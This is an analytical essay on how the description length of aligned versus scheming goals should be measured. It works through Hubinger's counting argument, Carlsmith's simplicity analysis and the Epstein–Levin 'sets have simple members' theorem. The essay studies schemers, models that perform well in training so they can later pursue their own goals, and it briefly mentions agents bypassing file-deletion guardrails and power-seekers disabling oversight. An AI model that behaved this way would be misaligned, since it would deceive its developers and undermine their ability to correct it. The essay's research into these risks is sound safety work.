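# Measuring the description length of the set of acceptable aligned goals

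## What does it mean to say that an aligned goal takes so many bits?

In AI safety, a schemer is a model that performs well in training so that it can later gain power for a goal of its own. It behaves as its developers hope while they test and correct it, because that is how it reaches deployment with its goal intact. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the case for expecting such models in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Some writers now use the word more broadly. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) applies it to any covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and its examples include coding agents that bypass guardrails against deleting files. Arguments about description length concern the narrower sense, in which a model games its own training.

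Those arguments start from cases where several motivations fit training equally well. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, imagine a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that grades its work. They ask which motivations would lead the agent to act in ways that training reinforces. A model that wants reward for its own sake would act this way. So would a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, since it has to be deployed before it can make any. A patchwork of narrow drives that happen to add up to high reward might too. All of these could look alike in training. They behave differently in deployment, where, as the follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, a power-seeking model like the one that wants paperclips may start disabling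 oversight.

If performance cannot separate the candidates, something else about training must. Mallen and Shlegeris call these other influences "implicit priors" and include habits left over from pretraining, the speed of different kinds of reasoning, and simplicity. The simplicity argument for scheming starts from the claim that nearly any long-term goal gives a model a reason to scheme, so a few of the goals that lead to scheming should be very simple. An aligned goal is more complicated because it has to match what people want. A training process that favors simple goals would therefore favor schemers.

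Put that way, the argument compares two numbers of bits. It is surprisingly easy to leave open what the bits are counting.

### Priors, bits and programs

A prior is a probability distribution over models or goals that describes which ones training favours before its data are taken into account. For simplicity, we hold the rest of the model fixed, including its knowledge and ability to plan, and consider only a prior over goals. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after training is proportional to its prior probability times how well it fits the training data. When two goals fit equally well, the data multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them is the same as in the prior.

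The number of bits a goal takes is minus log₂ of its prior probability, so a goal with probability 1/2 takes one bit, a goal with probability 1/1,024 takes ten, and each additional bit halves the probability. Carlsmith illustrates this with a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally suspect. If half of them are men, "the murderer is a man" takes one bit, while naming a particular man takes about ten. In the same way, a set of goals can take far fewer bits than any single goal in it.

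Carlsmith warns that if "simple" just means "probable under the prior", then the claim that simple goals are more probable is true by definition and predicts nothing. He calls this "trivial simplicity". To predict anything, the simplicity argument needs a measure of simplicity that does not come from the prior, and a reason to think that training favours what is simple by that measure.

The usual candidate for this measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object on a chosen universal computer (one that can run any program). A string of ten thousand ones and the first ten thousand digits of π both have low K because short programs can print them. A string of ten thousand coin flips almost certainly has K close to its own length, because there are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, and they can output fewer than 2ᵐ strings.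 Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, use this to show that fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits.

K is of limited use here because no algorithm computes it in general and because its value depends on the choice of computer. The choice changes K only up to a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates from one machine's language to the other's. This constant doesn't matter in theorems about ever longer strings, but it does matter for a claim that one goal is twelve bits simpler than another. Grünwald and Vitányi say that a bare statement of the form "K of this object equals that number" means little, and Carlsmith has the same worry about K in arguments for scheming.

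The universal prior is the probability distribution over the outputs of a universal computer that is fed random bits. A program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2⁻ℓ. No complete program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the programs' probabilities from adding up to more than 1. If an object's shortest program has length K, that program contributes 2⁻ᴷ to the object's probability. Longer programs for the same object add to this, but the total is still about 2⁻ᴷ. Objects with low complexity therefore have high probability, even though complexity and probability are defined separately.

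The dispute over whether to count longer programs resembles the dispute over goals. Nate Soares argues in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* that one should add up the probabilities of all the programs for a function instead of looking only at the shortest. Two programs of 17 bits then count as much as one of 16. In another of his examples, one 4-bit program predicts that the next symbol is 0 and three 5-bit programs predict a 1. Adding the probabilities favours 1, by 3/32 to 2/32, even though the shortest program predicts 0. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* makes the same point about hypotheses. Random code can produce a hypothesis because it has a short description, or because a vast number of long descriptions all lead to it.

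Neural networks suggest another sort of prior. A parameter prior is a probability distribution over a network's weights, such as the one from which developers draw the starting values. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. Many settings produce the same function, and a function's prior probability is the total probability of all the settings that produce it. This definition doesn't involve programs, so experiments are needed to find out whether such a prior favours low K.

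### Four quantities under one name

Developers need a model to have a goal that would be good enough if a capable AI pursued it, even if it isn't the best possible goal. The acceptable set, A, contains all such goals, including the ideal one. Its size depends on the tolerance, which is how far a goal may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. P(g) is the prior probability of a goal g. "The description length of aligned goals" could then mean any of four things.

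- The **cost of the ideal goal** is −log₂ P(g*), where g* is the best goal there is.
- The **cost of the simplest acceptable goal** is the lowest value of −log₂ P(g) for any g in A.
- The **cost of the acceptable set** is −log₂ P(A). Here P(A) is the prior mass of the set, the sum of P(g) over every goal in it.
- The **length of the membership test** is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes a goal and says whether it is acceptable.

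The first three are all logarithms of prior probabilities, so they can be compared directly. The length of the membership test is a different kind of thing, since it describes the boundary of the set and contains no information about how probable the goals inside are. (A related definition in Grünwald and Vitányi takes the complexity of a finite set to be the length of the shortest program that lists its members. Such a program becomes a test if one adds a fixed routine that looks for a match. To go the other way, one also has to know when the list is complete.)

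The three costs always fall in the same order. A sum of probabilities is at least as large as its largest term, so the acceptable set never costs more than its simplest member. The ideal goal is itself a member, so the simplest member never costs more than the ideal:

cost of the set ≤ cost of the simplest acceptable goal ≤ cost of the ideal goal.

There is also a limit on how far apart the set and its simplest member can be. If the set has N members, its prior mass is at most N times the probability of the most probable one. Taking logarithms gives

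cost of the simplest acceptable goal − cost of the set ≤ log₂ N.

The gap reaches log₂ N only when all the members are equally probable. In the town, the 500 men are equally probable at about ten bits each, so the gap is about nine bits. If one member has nearly all the probability, the gap is close to zero however many others there are.

For an example in between, suppose one acceptable goal has prior probability 2⁻²⁰ and 2¹⁵ others (32,768 of them) have probability 2⁻³⁰ each. The simplest acceptable goal takes 20 bits. Each of the others is about a thousand times less probable, but together they have probability 2¹⁵ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻¹⁵. Adding the simplest goal barely changes that total, so the acceptable set takes about 15 bits. The result depends on how many of the less probable goals there are, as the table shows.

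| Other acceptable goals, at 30 bits each | Cost of the simplest acceptable goal | Cost of the acceptable set | Share of the prior mass in the simplest goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 bits | 20 bits | 100% |
| 2⁵ | 20 bits | 19.96 bits | 97% |
| 2¹⁰ | 20 bits | 19 bits | 50% |
| 2¹⁵ | 20 bits | 14.96 bits | 3% |
| 2²⁰ | 20 bits | 10 bits | 0.1% |

Goals that each take ten more bits to describe than the simplest one are together about as probable as it is when there are about 2¹⁰ of them. In general, the number of goals has to grow as fast as their individual probabilities shrink. The example also takes its prior as given. Under a universal prior, the numbers can't be chosen as freely, because a theorem on simple members keeps the gap between the simplest goal and the whole set small for all but rather exotic sets.

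A difference of five bits is a factor of 32 in probability, which is enough to reverse a comparison. A single unacceptable goal of 17 bits would be eight times as probable as the simplest acceptable goal in the example, but about a quarter as probable as the whole acceptable set. Unacceptable goals come in sets too, so a fair comparison has to add up the probabilities on both sides.

The right measure of description length depends on how training selects a goal. To predict whether training will go well, one needs the probability that the model ends up with any acceptable goal. If training behaves like a draw from the prior after correction for the data, that probability depends on the total mass of the acceptable set. If training instead reliably found the single most probable goal, only the simplest acceptable goals would matter. Mallen and Shlegeris recommend the first picture, with predictions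 sampled from the corrected distribution. They also note that when the reward is flawed, the goals developers intend may earn slightly less of it than competing goals, so the tie in reward that made the prior decisive is no longer exact.

Measuring a target by everything that would count as hitting it is an old idea in this literature. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky scored an agent's success by counting the outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved, dividing by the number of all possible outcomes, and taking minus log₂ of the fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes. It scores two bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. Specifying that exact outcome would take three bits.

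### A long test can go with a cheap set

The length of the membership test is the quantity people most easily mistake for the number of bits needed to find an acceptable goal, but the two can differ by almost any amount. Suppose all 100-bit strings are acceptable except for 2²⁰ of them, about a million, chosen at random. A string picked at random is almost certainly acceptable, but a program that tests for membership must encode all the exceptions. Written out in full, they take up about 105 million bits. Ignoring their order saves about 20 million, and by the counting argument almost no such list can be compressed much below the remaining 85 million.

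If every 100-bit string has the same prior probability, the exceptions make up one part in 2⁸⁰ of the total, so a random string is almost certainly acceptable. Narrowing the choice to the acceptable set therefore takes about 10⁻²⁴ bits, even though the set's membership test is 85 million bits long.

The mismatch runs the other way as well. "Equal to the first 1,000 binary digits of π" is a short test, but under a uniform prior over 1,000-bit strings the one string that passes costs 1,000 bits. (A universal prior rules this case out, because a program that tries strings in order until one passes the test is itself a short description of a member.)

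The number of bits an aligned goal takes depends on how much prior mass the exceptions remove. A million random exceptions remove almost none, under either a uniform or a universal prior. A million exceptions chosen from the simplest strings would remove a large share of the mass under a universal prior, though the test for them might well be shorter than the test for the random ones.

According to Carlsmith, much of the discussion of scheming assumes that human values are complicated. If they are, a goal that captured them exactly would have a long description, and this ideal goal would be very improbable under a universal prior. The membership test is probably long too, since a program that sorts good-enough goals from bad ones may have to handle many odd cases that people care about. Neither fact determines how many bits it takes to specify the acceptable set, or even its simplest member.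 Mallen and Shlegeris note that practical alignment work now mostly aims at models that do as instructed in each context, rather than models that act on their developers' best long-term interests. If a goal of that modest kind is good enough, it belongs to the set, and its description need not contain a theory of human values. Whether it would be good enough in a very capable system is a question about tolerance that is open to dispute.

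None of this makes acceptable goals probable. Nearly all of the 100-bit strings pass, but goals are unlikely to be like that. If most long-term goals give a capable AI a reason to take power from people, then most goals are unacceptable, and the acceptable set may take many bits after all. That conclusion still needs a separate premise about how the prior assigns probability, for example that most simple goals are bad and that the goals that narrowly miss the ideal are either also bad or too few to add much probability.

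## Which quantity do the published arguments for scheming compare?

Carlsmith's discussion of simplicity builds on a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Deceptive alignment is Hubinger's term for scheming. He considers two accounts of which model training produces when several would perform equally well. In one, the outcome depends on the path training takes, such as which abilities a model develops first. In the other, training runs converge on much the same simple solution regardless of what happens early on. The argument about bits belongs to the second account, which Hubinger thought slightly more likely.

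He assumes that the training tasks are hard and varied enough that a model can only do well if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could do well on these tasks, and he describes them with an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, in which God is looking for humans who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he already has God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about doing what the Bible says and studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal might care about anything, and follows the Bible because he expects punishment if he doesn't. Christs and Luthers correspond to two kinds of aligned model, and Pascals correspond to schemers.

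### Counting the models of each kind

Hubinger starts by asking how many models of each kind there are. He says there is essentially one Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are more Luthers, because there are many equivalent copies of the Bible and many equivalent ways of understanding it. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can have almost any long-term goal. He concludes that specifying a Pascal probably takes fewer bits than specifying either of the others.

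That is a claim about whole sets, but the number of models in a set doesn't determine the set's description length. If each Pascal took 20 more bits to describe than each Luther, a million Pascals together would be only about as probable as a single Luther.

The same issue came up two years later in a debate about counting arguments in general. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that a larger number of possible schemers gives no reason to expect training to produce one. In the discussion under their post, one commenter said that Hubinger's count only works if the prior is roughly uniform over the ways of specifying a model. Another suggested a more charitable reading, in which the bits measure how hard it is to pick out a subset of networks from the distribution of initial weights. On that reading, Hubinger is counting the bits needed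 to pick out a set under a parameter prior, which is the right sort of quantity for predicting what training produces.

The count of one Christ then needs revising, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Hubinger answered a similar complaint by saying that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level in a talk. When an audience member asked what he meant by "model space", he said that he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions over all inputs. The same set of models can have quite different sizes in those two spaces.

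His count also includes the full variety of schemers' goals but leaves out most of the variety that tolerance would allow on the aligned side. Pascals differ in what they ultimately want, while Luthers differ in how they arrive at the same goal, and there is only one Christ. A model whose goal is slightly wrong but still good enough has no obvious place in any of these three groups.

### Comparing the simplest objectives

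Hubinger then offers what he calls "a slightly more concrete version of essentially the same counting argument". He divides a model into a world model, a procedure for searching through possible plans, and an objective for the search. The complexity of the whole model is roughly the sum of the complexities of these parts. He assumes the world model and the search procedure are equally complex in all three classes, so only the objectives differ in complexity, and he compares the simplest objective in each class.

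Hubinger compares the description lengths of the simplest members of the two classes and uses them to estimate the sizes of the classes. This gives the right difference between the classes if each class's description length is shorter than its simplest member's by the same amount, whether that amount is zero or ten bits. The comparison is misleading when this gap is much larger for one class than for the other.

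Hubinger's count gives one class of models a single member and schemers an enormous number. If his numbers were right, comparing only the simplest objective in each class would tend to understate the prior mass of schemers. If there are also many acceptable goals that fall short of the ideal, the comparison would understate the mass of aligned models too, and one would have to estimate both errors to know which class it favors.

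In the 2024 discussion, a commenter defending Belrose and Pope thought it was probably wrong to estimate the size of a class from its simplest member, and was unsure how Hubinger defined a member's complexity. Another commenter replied that the estimate is equivalent to a well-known approximation in algorithmic information theory, but might be too inaccurate for real neural networks. The two views are compatible, because an approximation that is provable under a universal prior may be poor under the prior given by a network's weights. Neither commenter quantified the error.

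### Carlsmith's four goals

In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith keeps Hubinger's division of a model into parts for much of his analysis, but he compares four classes of models, which differ in why they do well in training. An episode here is the stretch of activity over which training rewards the model's actions.

- For a model that simply wants what training was meant to reward, he takes the specified goal itself.
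- For a model that has picked up some other goal and earns full reward without gaming its training, he takes the simplest goal of that kind.
- For a model that wants reward within the episode, he takes the simplest way of wanting it.
- For a schemer, he takes the simplest goal that would motivate scheming.

The last three entries are each the simplest member of a set, but the first is one particular goal, chosen without searching for a simpler one nearby that would also be good enough. This makes sense for Carlsmith's purpose of comparing explanations of a model's good performance. It becomes a problem if one reads the first entry as the number of bits needed to specify an aligned goal.

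The specified goal isn't necessarily the ideal one. Carlsmith points out that it might be as simple as getting gold coins within the episode, though much of the discussion assumes something closer to acting on human values. A very capable AI that wanted gold coins might not be acceptable. A model with a slightly distorted version of a good goal would fall into the second class, along with models whose goals are dangerous. Because the acceptable set cuts across his classes, none of the four numbers is the description length of that set, or even of its simplest member.

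Carlsmith gives two possible reasons for comparing the simplest goals. Training might select the simplest model available, in which case the simplest member of each class is the right measure. Or the simplest model in each class might be a good approximation of the advantage that class gets from simplicity, in which case the doubts about Hubinger's estimate also apply here.

These two reasons also lead to different predictions about which goal a schemer would have. Carlsmith observes that if training selects very strongly for simple goals, and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with an extremely simple long-term goal. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest, training might produce a model with that goal even though all its training was about gold coins. He is skeptical of this, and notes that most stories about schemers give them goals related to their training. An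 argument from the total mass of schemers' goals doesn't make that prediction, because if a trillion goals share the mass about equally, a schemer is very unlikely to have the simplest one.

Carlsmith distinguishes the total prior probability of schemers from the simplicity of any individual schemer. Training might be likely to select a schemer because most of the prior probability lies on schemers, even if every individual schemer is more complicated than the typical aligned model. He therefore thinks the counting argument is best made without appealing to simplicity.

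He does see a connection between them, though. If many different goals can motivate scheming, then training can select a simple one from a larger set. Suppose all goals are listed from simplest to most complicated, and goals of a particular kind are scattered through the list at random. If one goal in a thousand is of that kind, the first will appear around the thousandth place. If one in a million is, the first will appear around the millionth. It takes about ten bits to write the number 1,000 and about twenty to write 1,000,000, so the simplest member of the larger class takes about ten fewer bits to describe. In this example, the size of a class affects the description length of its simplest member as well as the total mass of the class. Real goals may be arranged quite differently, and if the simplest goals happen to be harmless, a huge class of schemers further down the list would not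 have an especially simple member.

### When the later bits are free

Hubinger compared classes directly by their mass in a 2024 comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In that post, Belrose and Pope had argued that the reasoning behind the counting argument would also wrongly predict that networks memorize their training data and fail on anything new. Hubinger replied that they should count infinite strings of bits instead of what they had counted.

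The universal prior feeds a string of random bits to a computer. Every string that begins with a given 100-bit program runs that program, so the bits after the first 100 can take any value.

Hubinger again assumes that aligned and scheming models need the same world model and the same search procedure, and looks only at the objective. He defines three lengths:

- *a* is the length of the simplest aligned objective.
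- *l* is the minimum that any long-term objective needs.
- *b* is everything else needed to spell out some particular long-term objective.

The simplest objective that leads to scheming therefore takes *l* + *b* bits. Hubinger says he would normally argue that this is less than *a*. Here he supposes the opposite, to show that the counting argument doesn't depend on it. He assumes only that *l* is less than *a*, which gives

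*l* < *a* < *l* + *b*.

Suppose *a* is 100, *l* is 80 and *b* is 40. The simplest aligned objective then takes 100 bits and the simplest scheming one takes 120. Comparing these two favours alignment by 20 bits, a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

Hubinger argues that a schemer doesn't need any particular long-term objective. The first 80 bits ensure that the model has a long-term objective, and the next 40 determine which one. On his assumptions, any such objective makes the model a schemer. There are 2⁴⁰ ways to fill in those 40 bits, and each complete objective has probability 2⁻¹²⁰, so together they have probability 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰. The class of schemers is therefore as probable as a single 80-bit objective, and 2²⁰ times as probable as the 100-bit aligned objective. Counting the whole class removes *b* bits, which turns the schemers' 20-bit disadvantage into a 20-bit advantage.

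This argument involves both simplicity and counting, although one critic in the thread wondered whether it was purely about simplicity. The description length of the class is *l*, but that is the right number only because so many completions lead to the same kind of model. If only one did, the description length would be 120 bits.

The first *l* bits are more like a template with a blank than a membership test. They might amount to "over the long run, maximize whatever the next bits describe", so anything that fills the blank becomes a long-term objective.

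Hubinger allows that someone could dispute whether *l* is less than *a*, but he thinks *a* is probably greater than even *l* + *b*. If so, the simplest schemer is simpler than the simplest aligned model, and both measures favour schemers over the single aligned objective. The size of *b* is also open to question. Under a universal prior, it would be unusual for a class to take 40 fewer bits than its simplest member, because some way of filling in the blank is usually very short.

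The calculation is also sensitive to how many completions really produce a schemer. Some might describe nothing coherent. Others might describe goals that a model could achieve perfectly well without gaining power, or that give it no reason to protect itself from further training. Let *q* be the probability that random bits after the first *l* produce a goal that does lead to scheming. The mass of the class is then *q* × 2⁻ˡ, and its cost is

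*l* + log₂(1/*q*).

The table uses the same numbers as before, with the aligned objective held at 100 bits.

| Share of completions that lead to scheming | Cost of the class of schemers | Which side is favoured |
|---|---|---|
| all | 80 bits | schemers, by 2²⁰ |
| 1 in 2 | 81 bits | schemers, by 2¹⁹ |
| 1 in 2¹⁰ | 90 bits | schemers, by 2¹⁰ |
| 1 in 2²⁰ | 100 bits | neither |
| 1 in 2⁴⁰ | 120 bits | aligned, by 2²⁰ |

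Hubinger's argument can hold even if many long-term objectives don't lead to scheming. If half of them gave a model no reason to scheme, the description of the class would be only one bit longer. In this example, the whole advantage would disappear only if fewer than about one completion in a million led to scheming. In the last row, only one of the 2⁴⁰ completions works, so the description length of the class is again that of its simplest member.

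Extra machinery can reduce the schemers' advantage more than failed completions can. Carlsmith questions the assumption that schemers and other models differ only in their goals, because a schemer also has to work out why getting reward is useful and when to stop cooperating. If that reasoning took 20 more bits to specify, the descriptions of each schemer and of the whole class would be 20 bits longer, which would eliminate the advantage in the example. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith wrote that the extra thinking that scheming involves seems to him more important than the simpler goals it makes possible.

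### The aligned side is a class too

Hubinger counts every long-term objective that a schemer could have, but compares them with a single aligned objective. Someone pointed this out in a reply to his comment, saying he had implicitly assumed that only one structure other than a long-term objective could perform well enough in training. There might be many, such as objectives that aim at different things in the world model, all highly correlated with reward.

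The same reply said that having several objectives changes the result only by a constant factor, but that the same is true of the schemers. One could ignore constant factors in a theorem about ever longer programs, but here they are the whole argument, because the 40 free bits that put the schemers ahead are themselves a constant factor of 2⁴⁰.

To treat both sides alike in the earlier example, suppose that acceptable goals also share a common beginning, which takes 70 bits to specify. The simplest acceptable goal still takes 100 bits, which leaves 30. Suppose also that any way of filling in those 30 bits gives an acceptable goal. The acceptable set then takes 70 bits. Schemers as a class still take 80, so the acceptable set is favoured by ten bits, or a factor of about a thousand.

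| | Simplest scheming goal (120 bits) | All scheming goals (80 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| **Simplest acceptable goal (100 bits)** | acceptable, by 2²⁰ | schemers, by 2²⁰ |
| **All acceptable goals (70 bits)** | acceptable, by 2⁵⁰ | acceptable, by 2¹⁰ |

Hubinger's calculation is the top right cell. The bottom left cell contains the opposite mistake, which unfairly favors alignment. Only the top left and bottom right cells compare the same quantity on both sides. Both favor alignment here, but they can give different results. If the common beginning of the acceptable goals took 90 bits, the aligned class would take 90 bits and the schemer class 80, so schemers would be simpler as a class even though the simplest aligned goal would still be simpler than the simplest schemer.

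Whether something like the 70-bit beginning exists is an open question. An example might be "do what the user asks, and settle unclear requests in the way the next bits describe". If people could accept almost any way of settling unclear requests, nearly all of the remaining 30 bits would be free to vary. If most ways led a capable AI to do something terrible, few completions would be acceptable. If one completion in 2¹⁰ is acceptable, specifying the set takes 80 bits, the same as for the schemers. If only one in 2³⁰ is acceptable, it takes 100 bits, and Hubinger's comparison is correct.

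So his calculation compares the classes fairly for someone who already thinks that one goal dominates the acceptable set, but it can't show that one does. The asymmetry may well be real, because "any long-term objective" sounds far looser than "an objective that people would be happy with". But this is a claim about the share of completions that work on each side, and the argument needs evidence for it.

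Hubinger replied that the objection was exactly right. He said that more complex assumptions are harder to capture in a concrete mathematical model, and that he had chosen the simplest version he could. His main aim had been to show that a counting argument can be sound and also consistent with the fact that networks generalize well. The calculation does show that a class can be more likely overall even when its simplest member is less likely than the simplest member of the competing class, but which class is more likely depends on the description lengths one assumes.

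The objection also included goals that are neither exactly aligned nor scheming. A model might care about something closely correlated with reward, but only over a short period, so it would have no reason to seek power later. The reply was that such a model could be safe enough in practice. These goals complicate any comparison between only aligned and scheming goals.

Suppose, for example, that schemers take 80 bits to specify as a class, exactly aligned goals take 100, and these short-sighted goals together take 78. The short-sighted goals are then four times as probable as the schemers, and the exactly aligned goals have negligible probability. Including the short-sighted goals lowers the chance of getting a schemer from almost 100 percent to about 20 percent. If only exactly aligned goals count as acceptable, the chance of an acceptable model also falls, from about one in a million to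 one in five million. If the short-sighted goals count as acceptable too, that chance rises to about 80 percent.

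## Does the choice matter under a universal prior?

Hubinger's 2024 example assumes separately that the class of schemers takes 80 bits and that its simplest member takes 120. Under a universal prior, these assumptions aren't independent. Samuel Epstein and Leonid Levin proved that a set and its simplest member take nearly the same number of bits unless the set is very peculiar. Their theorem extends an older one about single objects.

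### Many long programs imply a short one

Let m(x) be an object's probability under the universal prior. It might seem that an object with no short program could still be quite probable, because a vast number of long programs output it. Levin's coding theorem, which Gregory Chaitin proved independently, rules this out. The version in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* is

−log₂ m(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + *c*,

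where the constant *c* depends on the universal computer but is the same for every object.

The first inequality holds because the shortest program is one of those that make up the total. The second needs a way to turn many long programs into one short one. A fixed program can do this by running all programs in parallel and keeping a running total, for each object, of the probability of the programs that have output it so far. Each time an object's total passes a new power of two, the fixed program reserves a new codeword for that object, about two bits longer than −log₂ of that total. There is always room for the new codeword because the totals for all objects add up to at most 1. The fixed program can decode any codeword by repeating this process, and *c* covers the fixed program's length. For instance, if 2²⁰ programs of 120 bits each output the same object, the object has probability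 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and gets a codeword of about 102 bits.

Summing the probabilities of all the programs for an object, as Soares recommends, instead of using only the shortest program, changes the object's description length by at most a constant. That constant can still change a prediction, as it did in his example with three 5-bit programs, where the two measures differ by 1.6 bits.

The theorem covers computers that print an object and halt. Peter Gács showed that no constant bounds the gap for machines that keep extending their output forever. But the gap grows no faster than the number of bits needed to specify the description length itself.

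### Why sets are harder

*Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin, 2012) considers two ways to measure how hard it is to produce a member of a set, when any member will do. One is the length of the shortest program that outputs a member, and the other is the probability that a universal computer fed random bits outputs one. The first is the description length of the simplest member, and the second gives a description length for the set as a whole. For an arbitrary set, these two lengths can differ greatly.

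Their example is the set of strings of a given length that have almost no shorter description, such as the 1,000-bit strings whose complexity is at least 990 bits. Every member has a description length of at least about 990 bits. But a program that just copies out the next 1,000 random bits might be a few dozen bits long, and more than 99.9 percent of the strings it prints belong to the set. The description length of the set as a whole is therefore only a few dozen bits.

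This has the same structure as Hubinger's calculation, with a short beginning followed by many bits that are free to vary, except that the set excludes all the simple endings. There are so few of these that removing them hardly changes the mass of the set, but it raises the description length of the simplest member from a few dozen bits to 990.

No algorithm can do this, because no algorithm computes K. Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, turned that observation into a general limit. For any finite set D,

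cost of the simplest member of D ≤ cost of D + I(D; H) + logarithmic terms.

H is the halting sequence, an infinite string with one bit for each program, which is 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can compute all of it. I(D; H) is the information that D contains about H, defined as K(D) − K(D | H), where K(D) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of D and K(D | H) is the length of the shortest such program with access to H. The difference is the number of bits saved by having access to H. The logarithmic terms grow like the logarithm of the other two terms on the right.

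In the example of the 1,000-bit strings, a program with access to the halting sequence could compute the complexity of every string and list the ones above 990, so K(D | H) is small. The theorem then implies that K(D) exceeds K(D | H) by roughly the whole gap, over 900 bits. Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, mentions this way of constructing a set whose members are all complex and calls it "less realistic", with a smiley.

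Levin's more realistic method is to pick a few long strings at random. With a little luck they are all complex, but then the set's description length is nearly as long as that of its members. For example, 1,024 random strings of 1,000 bits are together about 1,024 times as probable as a typical one, so the set's description length is ten bits shorter than a typical member's. About one random string in 1,024 can be shortened by ten bits, so the simplest member's description is probably about ten bits shorter too. Carlsmith's point that the simplest member of a larger class tends to be simpler works the same way, and the theorem extends it to every set that doesn't contain much information about H.

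### Where halting information could come from

Levin writes that there are "no ways (whether natural or artificial)" to generate a set with much of this information. For algorithms this is a theorem, which Epstein (2014) calls information non-growth in *Sets Have Simple Members*, a talk with the same title as the earlier paper. If an algorithm turns x into y, then y has at most a constant number of bits more information about the halting sequence H than x had. A process that also tosses coins could guess some bits of H, but each additional bit halves its chance of being right.

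Applying the theorem to nature requires an assumption about physics, which Levin describes as an informational version of the Church–Turing thesis. The original thesis holds that computers can carry out any effective procedure. If Levin's assumption is wrong and some physical process reveals the halting sequence, the theorem still holds, but sets with large gaps could occur in practice.

Whether the acceptable set has much information about the halting sequence depends on how one defines the set. If people judge goals one by one, and a computer with random bits could imitate everything their brains do, then the set of goals they accept has little such information, however complicated their values are. A definition like "goals whose pursuit never leads to catastrophe" could produce a set with much more, because it covers an unlimited future, and working out whether a process ever reaches a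 certain state can be as hard as the halting problem. Limiting the definition to the next billion years removes this difficulty, since a computer could in principle simulate each case to the end. Epstein and Levin don't discuss goals, so this application is an inference from their theorem.

### The proof

*The EL Theorem* (Epstein, 2019) gives a short proof based on random sampling. Suppose a set D has prior mass 2⁻²⁰, which corresponds to 20 bits, and suppose for now that a program can compute the prior.

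1. Draw 16 × 2²⁰ objects from the prior, which is about 17 million. On average, 16 of them belong to D.
2. The chance that every one of them misses D is (1 − 2⁻²⁰) raised to the power 16 × 2²⁰. This is less than e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million.
3. Now take a simple probability distribution Q over sets, and consider all the sets that cost at most 20 bits. A random list of 17 million objects misses, on average, sets with a total probability under Q of no more than e⁻¹⁶. At least one particular list must do as well as the average. A program can find the first such list by trying them in order, so everyone who runs it gets the same list.
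4. If D is a typical set under Q, this list must contain one of its members. The sets that the list misses are a tiny minority that a short program can identify, and belonging to that minority would make D atypical.
5. Describe the member by its position in the list, which takes 24 bits. Twenty of these come from the cost of the set, and the other four come from drawing 16 times as many samples as 1/m(D).

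To decode the position, one also needs to know Q, the cost of the set and the factor of 16. If *s* is the cost of the set and β is the factor by which one oversamples, the full bound is

K(x) < *s* + log₂ β + K(Q) + K(*s*) + K(log₂ β) + *c*.

Most of these terms are small, but K(Q) can be large because some sets, such as the set of nearly incompressible strings, are not typical of any simple distribution. Epstein proves that any such set has a lot of information about the halting sequence, which is why I(D; H) appears in the final theorem.

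No program can compute the universal prior, so the supposition that one can is false here. One can only approximate it from below, by running programs and adding each one's probability when it halts. A list that includes a member of every 20-bit set found so far might miss a set whose mass reaches the threshold later. Muchnik and colleagues treat this problem as a game. Alice gradually adds weight to objects, up to a total of 1, just as halting programs add probability. Bob can mark a limited number of objects. He tries to ensure that every set has a marked member by the time its weight reaches 2⁻ᵏ, except for some sets whose combined probability under Q is small.

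Bob marks objects at random. Whenever Alice adds weight ε to an object, he marks it with probability *r* × 2ᵏ × ε, where *r* plays the same role as the 16 above. When a set's weight reaches 2⁻ᵏ, the chance that none of its members has a mark is at most e⁻ʳ. On average, Bob marks at most about *r* × 2ᵏ objects, so giving the position of a marked object takes about *k* + log₂ *r* bits. Random marking gives Bob some chance of winning whatever Alice does, so Alice has no strategy that always wins. Because the game is finite, Bob must then have a deterministic strategy that always wins, and a program can find and play it.

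### Searching with a membership test

If a set has a membership test that a computer can run, there is a much simpler bound. Let the test be a program of *t* bits. Write another program that goes through all possible goals in order, runs the test on each, and prints the first one that passes. Apart from the test itself, this program has a fixed length *c*, so

cost of the simplest acceptable goal ≤ *t* + *c*.

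(The test doesn't even have to halt on goals that fail, since the program can run it on many goals in parallel and print the first one accepted.)

The bound guarantees that a set with a short test has a member with a short description, but it doesn't settle whether a set with a long test has one. For example, the set of all 100-bit strings except 2²⁰ random ones has a test of about 85 million bits, yet it almost certainly contains the string of 100 zeros, which a very short program can print. The Epstein–Levin theorem gives the right answer here because it uses the set's mass, which the exceptions barely reduce.

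The search bound means that a complete specification of what people would accept can't be much shorter than the simplest goal that meets it. If the specification took 10,000 bits, some acceptable goal would take about 10,000 bits or fewer. That goal would be good only if the specification were right. If the specification were just the best attempt so far, the first goal to meet it might do so because of a mistake in the specification.

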